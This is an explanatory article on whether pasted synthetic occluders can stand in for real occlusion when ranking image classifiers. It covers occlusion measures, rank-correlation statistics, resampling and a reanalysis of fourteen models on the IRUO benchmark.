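# Whether synthetic occlusion can replace real occlusion when ranking image classifiers

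## Occlusion, pasted occluders and the argument for using them

An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a picture, such as "tiger" or "bus". Occlusion occurs when something in front of the object hides part of it. Classifiers make more mistakes when that happens, so anyone choosing one for cluttered scenes wants to know which does best on partly hidden objects. Suppose a conservation group has six trained classifiers and wants to use one in a forest where animals stand behind branches, but every animal in its photograph collection is in full view. The group can easily measure accuracy on these photographs, but it needs to know how the six classifiers rank when branches hide part of the animal.

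A common solution is to add the occlusion artificially. The group pastes boxes or cut-out objects over the animals in its clear photographs, runs all six classifiers on the altered pictures and picks the one that performs best. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), for example, tests CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by laying grey patterns over the test pictures. One pattern slides in from the left to imitate a vehicle emerging from behind a building, and another uses six vertical bars to imitate vegetation.

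Pasted occluders can replace real ones for ranking classifiers only if both produce the same order. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, using the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) benchmark, and concluded that pasted occlusion is a reasonable substitute for comparing models.

Real occlusion is already in the scene when someone takes the picture, while synthetic occlusion is painted or pasted over a clear picture afterwards. The occluder is whatever hides the object. Researchers do not always define these terms the same way. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) use "real" occluders to mean photographed animals and furniture pasted over vehicles, which count as synthetic occlusion under the definition here.

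### Measuring how much is hidden

The calculation starts from masks. A mask is a grid the size of the picture, with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to a given thing and a 0 everywhere else. *SAM 3D* (2025), a paper on reconstructing objects in three dimensions from photographs, gives the mask of the part that stays in view as

$$M_{vis} = M_{obj} \odot (1 - M_{occ})$$

Here M_obj is the mask of the whole object, M_occ is the mask of the occluder, and the circled dot multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. A pixel in M_vis is 1 only if it belongs to the object and the occluder doesn't cover it. The visible share of the object is the number of 1s in M_vis divided by the number in M_obj, and the remainder is the hidden share.

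For example, a dog might cover 10,000 of the 40,000 pixels in a 200 by 200 picture. If someone pastes on a box of 8,000 pixels, with 6,000 landing on the dog and 2,000 on the grass beside it, 4,000 pixels of the dog stay visible and the hidden share is 60%.

Other researchers use different denominators. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) defines severity as the share of the whole picture that the occluder affects, which for the dog is 8,000 of 40,000 pixels, or 20%. The CLIP vehicle test also divides by the whole picture. *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models* (2017) divides the occluder's area by the area of the rectangle drawn around the object. If that rectangle holds 16,000 pixels, the dog is 50% occluded. The same picture can therefore count as 60%, 20% or 50% occluded, so "50% occlusion" results from two benchmarks are comparable only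 if both use the same denominator.

Kassaw and colleagues measure occlusion as a share of the object's own area and sort their pictures into two levels, up to half hidden and more than half hidden. In their appendix, they describe dividing the overlap by the object's area and subtracting the result from 1, which would give the visible share (40% for the dog). This looks like a mistake only in the description, because every model scores lower on the pictures labelled more than half hidden, for every type of pasted occluder, as one would expect if the labels are right.

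In a picture with real occlusion, nobody can count how many of an object's pixels are hidden. *Occluded Video Instance Segmentation* (Qi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced OVIS, the video dataset from which the IRUO pictures come. Annotators judged whether each object in each frame was fully visible, more than half visible, or more than half hidden. Comparing real with synthetic occlusion on these pictures therefore means comparing human judgments of occlusion with levels that software calculated by counting pixels.

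### The usual occluders and what they cost

The simplest occluder is a box of one colour, usually white, black or grey. A noise box has a random colour at every pixel, and a texture box has a repeating pattern, such as the zebra print Kassaw and colleagues used. They gave each box a random centre point in the picture and a random width and height averaging half the picture's side, then discarded boxes that covered less than 5% or more than 95% of the picture. All of this takes only computing time. The original label also still applies, because the box doesn't change what the object is. To calculate how much of the object is hidden, a researcher also needs the object's outline, which is fully visible in an unoccluded photograph.

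Cut-out objects take more work, since someone has to separate the occluder from its original photograph. *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification* (2020) made 240 occlusion patterns from 30 occluders cut out by hand. This labour has become easier to avoid. Kassaw and colleagues took their objects from COCO, a public photograph collection, and Gijzen and colleagues used segmentation software to extract foliage, smoke and rubble from natural pictures.

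The reason for the extra effort is that an occluder both removes information about the object and adds distracting patterns of its own, according to Gijzen and colleagues. A plain grey box mostly just removes information. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cat in front of the target, where the parts of a network that respond to fur will respond to the cat and distort what the network computes about the object behind it. When Gijzen and colleagues tested a car classifier trained without occlusion, vegetation and rubble lowered its accuracy more than plain grey did.

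Real occlusion takes a lot of work to collect and label. For OVIS, Qi and colleagues told the annotation team to leave out videos with a single foreground object, a clean background, or objects whose full contour was always visible. The team delivered 8,644 candidates, and the researchers accepted 901. One annotator labelled each accepted video, another checked the labels, and the research team checked them again. Drawing the hidden parts of objects takes even longer. In *Semantic Amodal Segmentation*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2015) asked annotators to outline whole objects, including the parts they could not see, which took about two minutes per region and 15 to 18 minutes per picture. *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), a survey, adds that the work requires good drawing skills. Even then, the outline of the hidden part is a guess. Hudson and Smith (2026) give this as a reason for building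 their video dataset, *Real-VAS*, by compositing. When the occluder is added afterwards, the unoccluded original provides the exact outline of the hidden part.

These figures somewhat overstate what a classifier test would require, because it needs only a label and a rough occlusion level for each object, not a pixel-accurate outline. Researchers would still have to search for suitable scenes, and roughly nine in ten candidates for OVIS were unsuitable.

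Kassaw and colleagues describe pasting as "placing (i.e., inpainting)" an occluder over the object. In computer vision, however, inpainting usually means filling a missing region so that it fits its surroundings, as *Ultra High-Resolution Image Inpainting with Patch-Based Content Consistency Adapter* (2025) describes. The term comes from art conservation, where restorers fill in the damaged parts of a painting. An inpainting program in the usual sense could remove the branch and invent a plausible flank for the deer. Here, "inpainting an occluder" always means adding the branch.

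### The classifiers under comparison

Most of the models in these tests belong to one of two families. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Early filters respond to local features such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. VGG, ResNet and ResNeXt, from oldest to newest, are convolutional networks.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses attention to calculate how much each patch draws on every other patch. Information can therefore pass directly between distant parts of the picture, and the model can give little weight to patches that show only the occluder. ViT is the original design; DeiT and Swin are later variants, and Swin computes attention in a hierarchy of local windows.

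Augmentation is a training method that can be used with either family. The developer alters the training pictures so that the model learns to rely on more than one cue. Mixup averages the pixels of two whole pictures, CutMix replaces a piece of one picture with a piece of another, and Cutout covers a piece with a plain box. CutMix and Cutout produce pictures that look very much like synthetic occlusion, so training with them may prepare a model better for pasted occluders than for real branches.

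### What a substitute test has to preserve

A proxy is a test used in place of one that is harder to run, and a proxy for real occlusion could preserve several things. It could give the same absolute accuracy, so that a model scoring 75% on pictures with pasted occluders also scores 75% on real ones. It could give the same loss of accuracy relative to clear pictures. Or it could give only the same ranking of models. Two models in the results published by Kassaw and colleagues show how much these measures can differ. The occluded pictures in this comparison have up to half of the object hidden.

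| Model | Clear pictures | Real occlusion | White boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin (transformer) | 89.1% | 75.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.3% | 65.1% | 74.4% |

Absolute accuracy does not carry over from white boxes to real occlusion. Swin scores 13 points higher under white boxes. The drop in accuracy from unoccluded images, calculated here from the published accuracies, does not carry over either. Real occlusion lowers accuracy by 14.0 points for Swin and 14.2 for ResNet-50. White boxes lower it by 0.8 and 4.9 points, which on their own would suggest that occlusion hurts ResNet-50 six times as much. Swin is still ahead of ResNet-50 in every column.

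The discussion below concerns only the ranking of classifiers. Kassaw and colleagues state explicitly that they test pasted occlusion as a proxy for the "relative accuracy" of competing models, which is all a group choosing among six classifiers needs. A pasted test cannot support a promise to a client that a classifier will reach a certain accuracy in the forest.

### The argument for substitution

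The argument for trusting a ranking based on pasted occluders starts from the finding that a set of models ranked similarly on real and synthetic occlusion. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning for artificial weather and lighting. Using such a finding to make a decision about new classifiers requires accepting four premises.

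1. The real and synthetic test sets differ in the occluder and in little else.
2. The measure of agreement would have exposed a disagreement.
3. The synthetic ranking tells more about the real one than unoccluded accuracy already does.
4. The agreement carries over to models, training methods and occluders that were not in the test.

The premise about the test sets is hard to meet because pasting begins with unoccluded objects, which may also be larger in the frame, sharper, or further from others of their kind than partly hidden ones. Kassaw and colleagues drew both kinds of picture from the same videos, which narrows the gap, but the pasted pictures still show different moments from the really occluded ones. If the surroundings differ as well as the occluder, either could cause the two rankings to differ or to agree.

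Whether the measure would have exposed a disagreement depends largely on which models are in the test. Suppose there are four strong models and four weak ones. Any sensible test will rank the strong models above the weak ones. A rank correlation, which runs from -1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, will then be well above zero even if the pasted test gets the order within the strong group entirely wrong. The hard choice for someone deploying a classifier is among the four strong models, and a correlation over all eight is least informative about that choice.

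The comparison with unoccluded accuracy matters because the conservation group already has that figure. Good models tend to do well on every test, so a pasted test could agree with real occlusion only because both reflect general ability, with the boxes adding nothing. Kassaw and colleagues report that a model's relative accuracy on clear pictures predicts its relative accuracy under real occlusion well. Pasting is therefore worth even the small effort it takes only if the pasted ranking is closer to the real one than the clear ranking is, or at least corrects some of the clear ranking's errors.

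Users rely on the agreement between synthetic and real occlusion carrying over to new cases, but early evidence suggests caution. Zhu and colleagues added a memory component to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to restore incomplete patterns. The addition raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on pictures with plain masks but brought no gain on pictures with pasted animals and furniture. A developer who had tested only with plain masks would have adopted a change that doesn't help with a different pasted occluder, let alone a real one.

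Even the colour of the occluder can affect some models more than others. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew identical lines across photographs in black, in a colour from the object and in a colour from the scene. The older convolutional networks and one transformer, Swin, did worst with black lines, while the other two transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did worst with scene-coloured lines. A test that uses only black occluders could therefore put the older convolutional networks at a disadvantage that they would not have when leaves hide the object. The experiment covered only 80 photographs, and the colour effects in ViT and MaxViT were small.

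## What it means for two rankings to agree

A test that covers parts of images only with black boxes may rank a classifier too high or too low, and the harm depends on which classifier moves and how far. Two versions of rank correlation are common, and they can give quite different values for the same pair of rankings.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Take five invented classifiers, each tested once on pictures with real occlusion and once on pictures with synthetic occlusion.

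| Model | Real accuracy | Synthetic accuracy | Real rank | Synthetic rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 83% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 74% | 86% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 80% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 65% | 74% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 58% | 76% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rho, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, uses the distance between each model's two ranks. When no models tie, it is

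$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of model i. The squared differences in the table add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because of the squaring, one model that moves four places lowers rho as much as sixteen models that each move one place.

Kendall's tau, from 1938, looks at pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

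$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five models make ten pairs. The two tests rank eight of the pairs in the same order and two, A and B and D and E, in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

A rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6 can describe the same two rankings, so comparing one paper's rho with another's tau makes no sense. Tau is easier to interpret because the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, or 20% for a tau of 0.6 (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026). *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses small language models to predict the ranking of large ones and reports the share of correctly ordered pairs directly. A coin toss would get half the pairs right, so 75% correct is only halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

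### Ties

Models with the same accuracy each get the average of the ranks they occupy together. For example, Kassaw and colleagues rank DeiT and DeiT trained with CutMix 4.5 each, because both score 72.9% when real occluders hide up to half the object. The formula for rho above is not exact when there are ties, but the general definition, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, still applies. If the synthetic test had given A and B 86% each, both would have rank 1.5 and rho would be 0.872, while the formula above would give 0.875.

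A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the variants of tau differ in what they do with it. Tau-a still divides by all ten pairs, so a tie between A and B on the synthetic test gives (8 − 1)/10 = 0.70. Tau-b adjusts the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_s)}}$$

T_r is the number of pairs tied only on the real test, and T_s is the number tied only on the synthetic test. In the example, tau-b is 7/√(9 × 10), or 0.74.

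Neither variant gives a proxy credit for correctly showing that two models are equally good. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example with six items, four of which are truly tied. One set of scores keeps the four ties and swaps the other two items, so it gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong. Another breaks every tie and gets 6 wrong. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. *Ties Matter* proposes counting a correctly predicted tie as a correct pair, which gives 93% and 60%. Exact ties between classifiers tested on thousands of pictures mostly come from rounding, so how they are counted rarely changes the result much. It matters more if a researcher treats models as tied whenever the gap between them is too small to trust.

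### Why the correlation of accuracies is different

Pearson correlation can also be applied to the accuracies themselves. It then measures how closely the models fall on a straight line in a plot of synthetic accuracy against real accuracy. A high correlation helps predict one accuracy from the other, but the ranking can still be useless.

Suppose four good models score 76%, 75%, 74% and 73% under real occlusion and 80%, 81%, 82% and 83% under pasted occluders, while a fifth scores 40% and 45%. The pasted test reverses the order of the four good models. Pearson correlation is still 0.99, because the fifth model scores far below the other four on both tests, and that gap is much larger than the differences among the four. Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2.

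Conversely, if the synthetic test keeps every model in order but squeezes the best scores together near 100%, both rank correlations are 1 but Pearson correlation is lower. Deutsch and colleagues show both effects with invented machine translation scores. They recommend reporting Pearson and Kendall together when both the linear relationship and the order matter, but only the order matters for ranking classifiers.

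### Measures closer to the decision

Rank correlations weight all parts of the ranking equally, but the conservation group will install only one classifier. The most direct check for the group is therefore whether the same model ranks first on both tests. In the five-model example, B ranks first on the synthetic test but A ranks first on the real one.

A wrong winner may cost a lot or almost nothing. The loss from trusting the synthetic test is

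$$L = a_{real}(\text{real winner}) - a_{real}(\text{synthetic winner})$$

where a_real is accuracy under real occlusion. Choosing B instead of A costs 76 − 74 = 2 points. Picking one of the five at random would cost 7.2 points on average, so the synthetic test is well worth having in this case even though it names the wrong winner.

A high rho does not guarantee that a synthetic test picks the best model, or even one that scores close to it. Suppose a synthetic test of fourteen models moves the fourth-best model to first place and leaves the others in order. Three models each drop one place and one rises three, so the squared differences in rank add up to 12, which gives a rho of 0.97 and a tau of 0.93. If the best model scores 76% under real occlusion and the fourth-best scores 70%, a buyer who relies on the synthetic test gets a model that scores 6 points below the best.

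*RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 language models on how well they predict the effects of changes in a company, once on a benchmark and once on real changes. Rho between the two rankings is 0.92, and the benchmark orders 89% of pairs correctly, but the model ranked second on the benchmark is fifth on the real changes. The models from fourth to eighth place have nearly equal scores on the real changes, so small differences are enough to change their order.

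The whole list can still matter, for example if the group discovers that only D and E run on its cameras. The useful measure then is the share of pairs that swap order among those whose real accuracies differ by more than some margin m:

$$S(m) = \frac{\text{swapped pairs with a real gap above } m}{\text{all pairs with a real gap above } m}$$

In the example, two of the ten pairs swap, or 20%. Of the eight pairs with a real gap of more than 3 points, one swaps (D and E, 7 points apart), or 12.5%. No pair more than 7 points apart swaps. The group should choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how large a difference in accuracy matters to them.

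### How much of the ranking is luck

Every accuracy depends on which pictures happened to be in the test set. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary from one set of pictures to another. For a model with accuracy p on n independent pictures,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy on 1,000 pictures, the standard error is 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 72.3% to 77.7%.

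It would be a mistake to compare two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because both have seen the same pictures. If a picture is blurred and both models miss it, it lowers both scores and says nothing about which is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the models on each item instead. For classifiers, the difference is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise. If b is the share of pictures that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right,

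$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose classifier A scores 76% and classifier B 74% on the same 1,000 pictures, with A alone right on 8% and B alone right on 6%. The standard error of the 2-point gap is 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 if the classifiers had been tested on separate sets of pictures. Even with the smaller error, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so B could still be the better model.

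Miller also gives a formula for how many items a test needs. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time. With the disagreement between A and B assumed above, the formula gives about 2,740 pictures for a 2-point gap.

These formulas assume independent pictures, but frames from one video are often near-copies. In an extreme case, if 1,000 pictures came from 50 videos with 20 frames each, and a model got either all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong, the test would contain only 50 independent observations. The standard error at 75% accuracy would then be 6.1 points instead of 1.4. Real cases fall in between. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

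This concern applies to the IRUO benchmark of Kassaw and colleagues. Its main partition has about 26,400 test pictures, taken from a collection of about 600 videos. If the videos were split in the same proportion as the objects, with roughly 30% used for testing, the test pictures come from only around 180 videos. For a model that scores 75% on the whole test set, the standard error is 0.3 points if every picture is independent and 3.2 points if the model gets either all or none of the pictures from each video right. The true value lies between these, and it will be larger for any single occlusion level, which has fewer pictures.

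### Resampling a ranking

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a ranking, which has no simple formula. A researcher draws a new test set at random from the existing one, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then scores every model on the new set to get a new ranking. After a few thousand repetitions, the researcher can report how often each model came first, or the range that covers 95% of the values of rho.

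When frames from the same video are nearly identical, each draw has to take whole videos. If the test has 180 videos, each repetition draws 180 videos with replacement and uses all the frames of each. If it drew individual frames instead, almost every video would appear in every sample, and the rankings would look far more stable than they are. When the real and pasted pictures come from the same videos, as in IRUO, one draw of videos should supply both, to preserve whatever the two tests have in common.

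*Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) applied the bootstrap to 56 competition tasks from 2015 in which teams submitted programs to outline structures in medical images. First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks when the programs were scored by the Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap, and in 11% and 9% with two measures of distance. In one task, removing a single test case could put a different team first, and which team depended on the case removed. Medical competitions have small test sets, with a median of 20 cases in the paper's wider survey, so a benchmark with thousands of pictures should produce more stable rankings, though how much more stable depends on the number of videos.

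Kassaw and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their rankings may be random, and that a bootstrap sample of pictures with one type of occluder might also reorder the models.

Bootstrapping the test items also gives an interval for rho. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed questions with giveaway wording from a test of truthfulness and compared the rankings of 14 language models before and after. Rho was 0.915, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.99. Because the bootstrap resamples only the questions and keeps the same 14 models, the interval does not measure how rho would vary with a different set of models.

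### The ceiling on agreement

Two noisy rankings will usually disagree somewhere even when both tests measure the same thing. Suppose that pasted occluders affect classifiers in the same way as real ones, and that A is truly 1 point better than B. Each test set has 1,000 independent pictures, and as before the models differ on 14% of them. The standard error of the gap is then 1.2 points, and each test has about a 20% chance of putting B ahead. The tests disagree when exactly one of them puts B ahead, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. With 4,000 pictures in each set, the chance of disagreement falls to about 9%.

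*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for learning from tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size. As the benchmarks grow, the expected disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the two models that are hardest to tell apart. Adding test images therefore quickly settles the order of models that differ widely in performance, and the remaining disagreement comes from models that perform almost equally well.

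A researcher should compare the rho between real and synthetic occlusion with the highest value that the noise allows, which is below 1. The researcher can estimate that value by randomly splitting the real test set's videos into two halves, ranking the models on each half, calculating rho between the two rankings, and averaging the result over many such splits. Splitting by frame instead of by video would put nearly identical frames in both halves and make the estimate too high.

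The halves are noisier than the full set, so their correlation is too low as an estimate of the full set's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction from psychological testing, turns a correlation r between halves into an estimate for the full set:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the real halves correlate at 0.85, the full real set has a reliability of about 0.92. The synthetic set has noise as well. If its halves correlate at 0.92, its reliability is 0.96. When the noise in the two sets is independent, the highest correlation to expect between them is about

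$$\rho_{max} \approx \sqrt{R_{real} \times R_{syn}}$$

or 0.94 in this example. An observed rho of 0.90 would then leave little disagreement to blame on the occluders, whereas 0.70 would leave a lot. These corrections are exact only for Pearson correlation and approximate for ranks, so the second decimal means little.

Comparing samples of the same size avoids the formulas. *BenchBrowser* (2026) calculates tau between the model rankings on two random subsets of a benchmark to judge how stable the ranking is at that sample size. For occlusion, a researcher could rank the models on half of the real videos, then compare that ranking with the rankings on the other half and on an equal number of pasted pictures from that other half. If both agree with the first ranking about equally well, the type of occluder makes little difference to the order.

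A reference of this kind can change how we interpret a result. In *Judging by the Cover*, the ranking of models without the giveaway questions had a rho of 0.915 with the ranking on the full test. Randomly chosen subsets of the same size had an average rho of 0.961 with the full test, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so chance could account for the reordering.

The ceiling is less reliable when the two test sets share material. Real and pasted pictures from one video may show the same dog against the same grass, and a model that happens to classify that dog well scores higher on both tests. This raises rho, possibly above the calculated ceiling, even though the pasted occluders are no more realistic.

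Noise also affects the measured loss from choosing the wrong winner. This loss can't be negative, because the real winner is by definition the model with the highest measured accuracy. Even if two models are equally good, the loss will therefore average slightly above zero over repeated tests, and a measured loss of half a point may be due to noise alone.

### Strong and weak models in the same test

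Mixing strong and weak models raises a rank correlation. In the earlier example with four of each, suppose the synthetic test always ranks the strong group ahead but orders the models within each group at random. Of the 28 pairs, the 16 that pair a strong model with a weak one are always ordered correctly, and each of the other 12 has an even chance of being ordered correctly. Tau then averages 0.57 and rho averages 0.76.

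For groups of equal size m among n models, the average is

$$E[\rho] = 1 - \frac{m^2-1}{n^2-1}$$

If a synthetic test puts three groups of four models in the correct order but orders the models within each group at random, its ranking will still have an average Spearman's rho of 0.90 with the real ranking. Rankings like these would usually differ significantly from random order on a test such as the Friedman test that Kassaw and colleagues used, even though the synthetic test can't tell any model from its close competitors.

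The effect appears in research on search engines, where language models are a cheap proxy for human judges of search results. An earlier study ranked 75 systems using each kind of judge and reported a tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the 15 weakest systems, which any test would place at the bottom, and tau fell to 0.84. The drop is modest, and the rankings still agree on the order of 92% of the pairs. With only a dozen models, a few weak ones can make a much larger difference.

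A benchmark ranks models more dependably when it spreads their scores widely relative to its noise. Heineman and colleagues measured how far apart models score on a benchmark and how much a model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. Neither figure alone predicted how well the ranking of small models would match the ranking of large ones, but the ratio of the first to the second did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. However, a high correlation between two rankings of models with widely spaced scores doesn't show that the rankings would agree on models with similar scores.

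One check is to recalculate rho among the strong models alone, but this leaves few models to compare. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a test that ranks at random will match the real order exactly about 4% of the time. Counting swapped pairs separately for models with narrow and wide gaps under real occlusion uses more of the data. In the example with three groups of four, 14% of all pairs are in the wrong order on average, but the figure is 0% for pairs from different groups and 50% for pairs within a group.

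## The direct test: fourteen models under real and pasted occluders

Kassaw and colleagues ranked fourteen classifiers under real occlusion and again under five kinds of pasted occluder. Plain white and black boxes gave rankings fairly close to the real one. Cut-out objects look the most natural but gave a less similar ranking, and zebra-print boxes gave the least similar. ViT ranked in the middle when real occluders hid up to half of the object, but it came last under all five pasted occluders.

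### From OVIS videos to IRUO pictures

Qi and colleagues made OVIS for programs that outline objects and follow them through a video, but a classifier needs pictures of single objects, each with one label. To get these, Kassaw and colleagues took the rectangle that OVIS provides around each object in a frame, lengthened its shorter side to make a square, enlarged the square by 20 pixels and cut it out. Each crop keeps the object's label and its occlusion level from OVIS: 0 for fully visible, 1 for up to half hidden and 2 for more than half hidden.

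The labels for OVIS's official test videos are secret because a competition is still running, so the researchers divided the training videos into their own training and test sets. They kept each video whole, so no object appears in both sets. They also dropped boats and vehicles, because very few of these were ever fully visible. That left 23 classes, 19 of them animals, and about 88,000 images, roughly 70% of them for training. The ranking under real occlusion comes from this dataset, called IRUO-Base.

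The other five rankings come from IRUO-Synthetic, which contains a copy of each level 0 picture in IRUO-Base for each of five types of occluder: white boxes, black boxes, noise boxes, zebra-print boxes, and objects cut out of COCO photographs. It has 24,500 test pictures, or about 4,900 per type.

The placement rules differ between boxes and cut-outs. Box widths and heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the picture's side, so in a picture 200 pixels wide, about two thirds of the boxes would be between 40 and 160 pixels wide. A cut-out always takes up a quarter of the picture's area, and its centre always falls in the middle half of each dimension, between pixels 50 and 150 in this example.

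Every cut-out covers a quarter of the picture, so it can hide more than half of an object only if the object fills less than half of the picture. If each picture gets one cut-out, as the description implies, the level 2 cut-out test contains no object that fills most of its crop. Any difference between boxes and cut-outs could therefore come from their size, their position or which targets they cover, as well as from their appearance.

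### Fourteen models from seven designs

The test includes three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50) and three vision transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin). The seventh design, CompositionalNet, is a convolutional network built for occlusion. It groups what it detects into parts and assigns each part to the object or to an occluder. ResNeXt, DeiT and Swin each appear three times: plain, with Mixup and with CutMix. ResNeXt appears a fourth time with Deep Feature Augmentation, which collects differences between occluded and unoccluded objects and adds them to the network's internal features.

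Ten of the fourteen models are versions of just three networks. Versions of the same network share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the test covers less variety than fourteen separate designs would.

All the models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the unoccluded IRUO training pictures for up to 50 passes, tuning the learning rate and related settings separately for each model. They left out occluded pictures because earlier work had suggested that training on them doesn't help. The version with Deep Feature Augmentation is a partial exception, since its extra training used COCO cut-outs of objects outside the 23 classes, such as stop signs and refrigerators.

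### How well the rankings agree

The table gives accuracy under real occlusion of up to half the object, followed by each model's rank under the six types of occluder.

| Model | Real accuracy | Real | White | Black | Noise | Zebra | Cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin + Mixup | 76.0% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Swin | 75.1% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Swin + CutMix | 74.4% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
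| DeiT | 72.9% | 4.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DeiT + CutMix | 72.9% | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeiT + Mixup | 72.8% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| ResNeXt | 66.5% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| ViT | 65.9% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| ResNeXt + Mixup | 65.5% | 9 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| ResNeXt + Deep Feature | 64.3% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
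| ResNeXt + CutMix | 64.0% | 12 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| VGG-16 | 60.9% | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| CompositionalNet | 50.8% | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

Kassaw and colleagues judged the rankings from a line plot. They observed that no two types of occlusion gave the same order, but that the orders were always very similar. Solid boxes and cut-out objects appeared closest to real occlusion. They also used a significance test to reject the hypothesis that the rankings were random. They concluded in favour of pasted occlusion, but cautioned that it will be a better proxy for large differences in accuracy than for small ones.

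The published results do not include correlations between the ranking under real occluders and the rankings under pasted ones, so the Spearman's rho values below were calculated from the published ranks.

| Pasted occluder | Level 1 | Level 1 without ViT | Level 2 | Level 2 without ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
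| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cut-out objects | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At both levels, cut-outs agree with real occlusion less well than white, black or even noise boxes do, so they are not among the closest matches. This counts against the assumption that a more natural-looking occluder must give a more trustworthy ranking, but with only fourteen models, a gap such as 0.81 against 0.87 could be due to chance.

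Six of the models, the DeiT and Swin versions, are well ahead of the other eight under real occlusion. A test that always put those six ahead but ordered the models within each group at random would average a rho of 0.74, which serves as a baseline for the correlations. Cut-outs score slightly above this baseline, and zebra print scores below it at both levels.

The size of a model's lead, like its absolute accuracy, doesn't carry over from cut-outs to real occlusion. At level 1, the six leading transformers beat the seven convolutional models (counting CompositionalNet) by an average of 11.6 points under real occlusion and 22.4 points under cut-outs. A buyer who relied on cut-outs would pick the right family but might pay far too much for the improvement.

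### Large gaps, small gaps and the winner

The reservation about small differences can be checked against the published accuracies. At level 1, 69 of the 91 pairs of models are more than 2 points apart under real occlusion. With white, black or noise boxes, only two of those pairs are in the wrong order, and both involve ViT. With cut-outs, four are in the wrong order, and with zebra print, eight are.

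The results are much worse for the closer pairs. Excluding one tie, 21 pairs are within 2 points of each other under real occlusion. White boxes swap nine of them, and cut-outs and zebra print swap twelve each, while chance would swap ten or eleven. Some of these swaps are probably noise in the real ranking rather than a failure of the pasted one, since a different set of videos might shift a gap by 2 points. Either way, a pasted test offers little help in choosing between ResNeXt and ResNeXt with Mixup.

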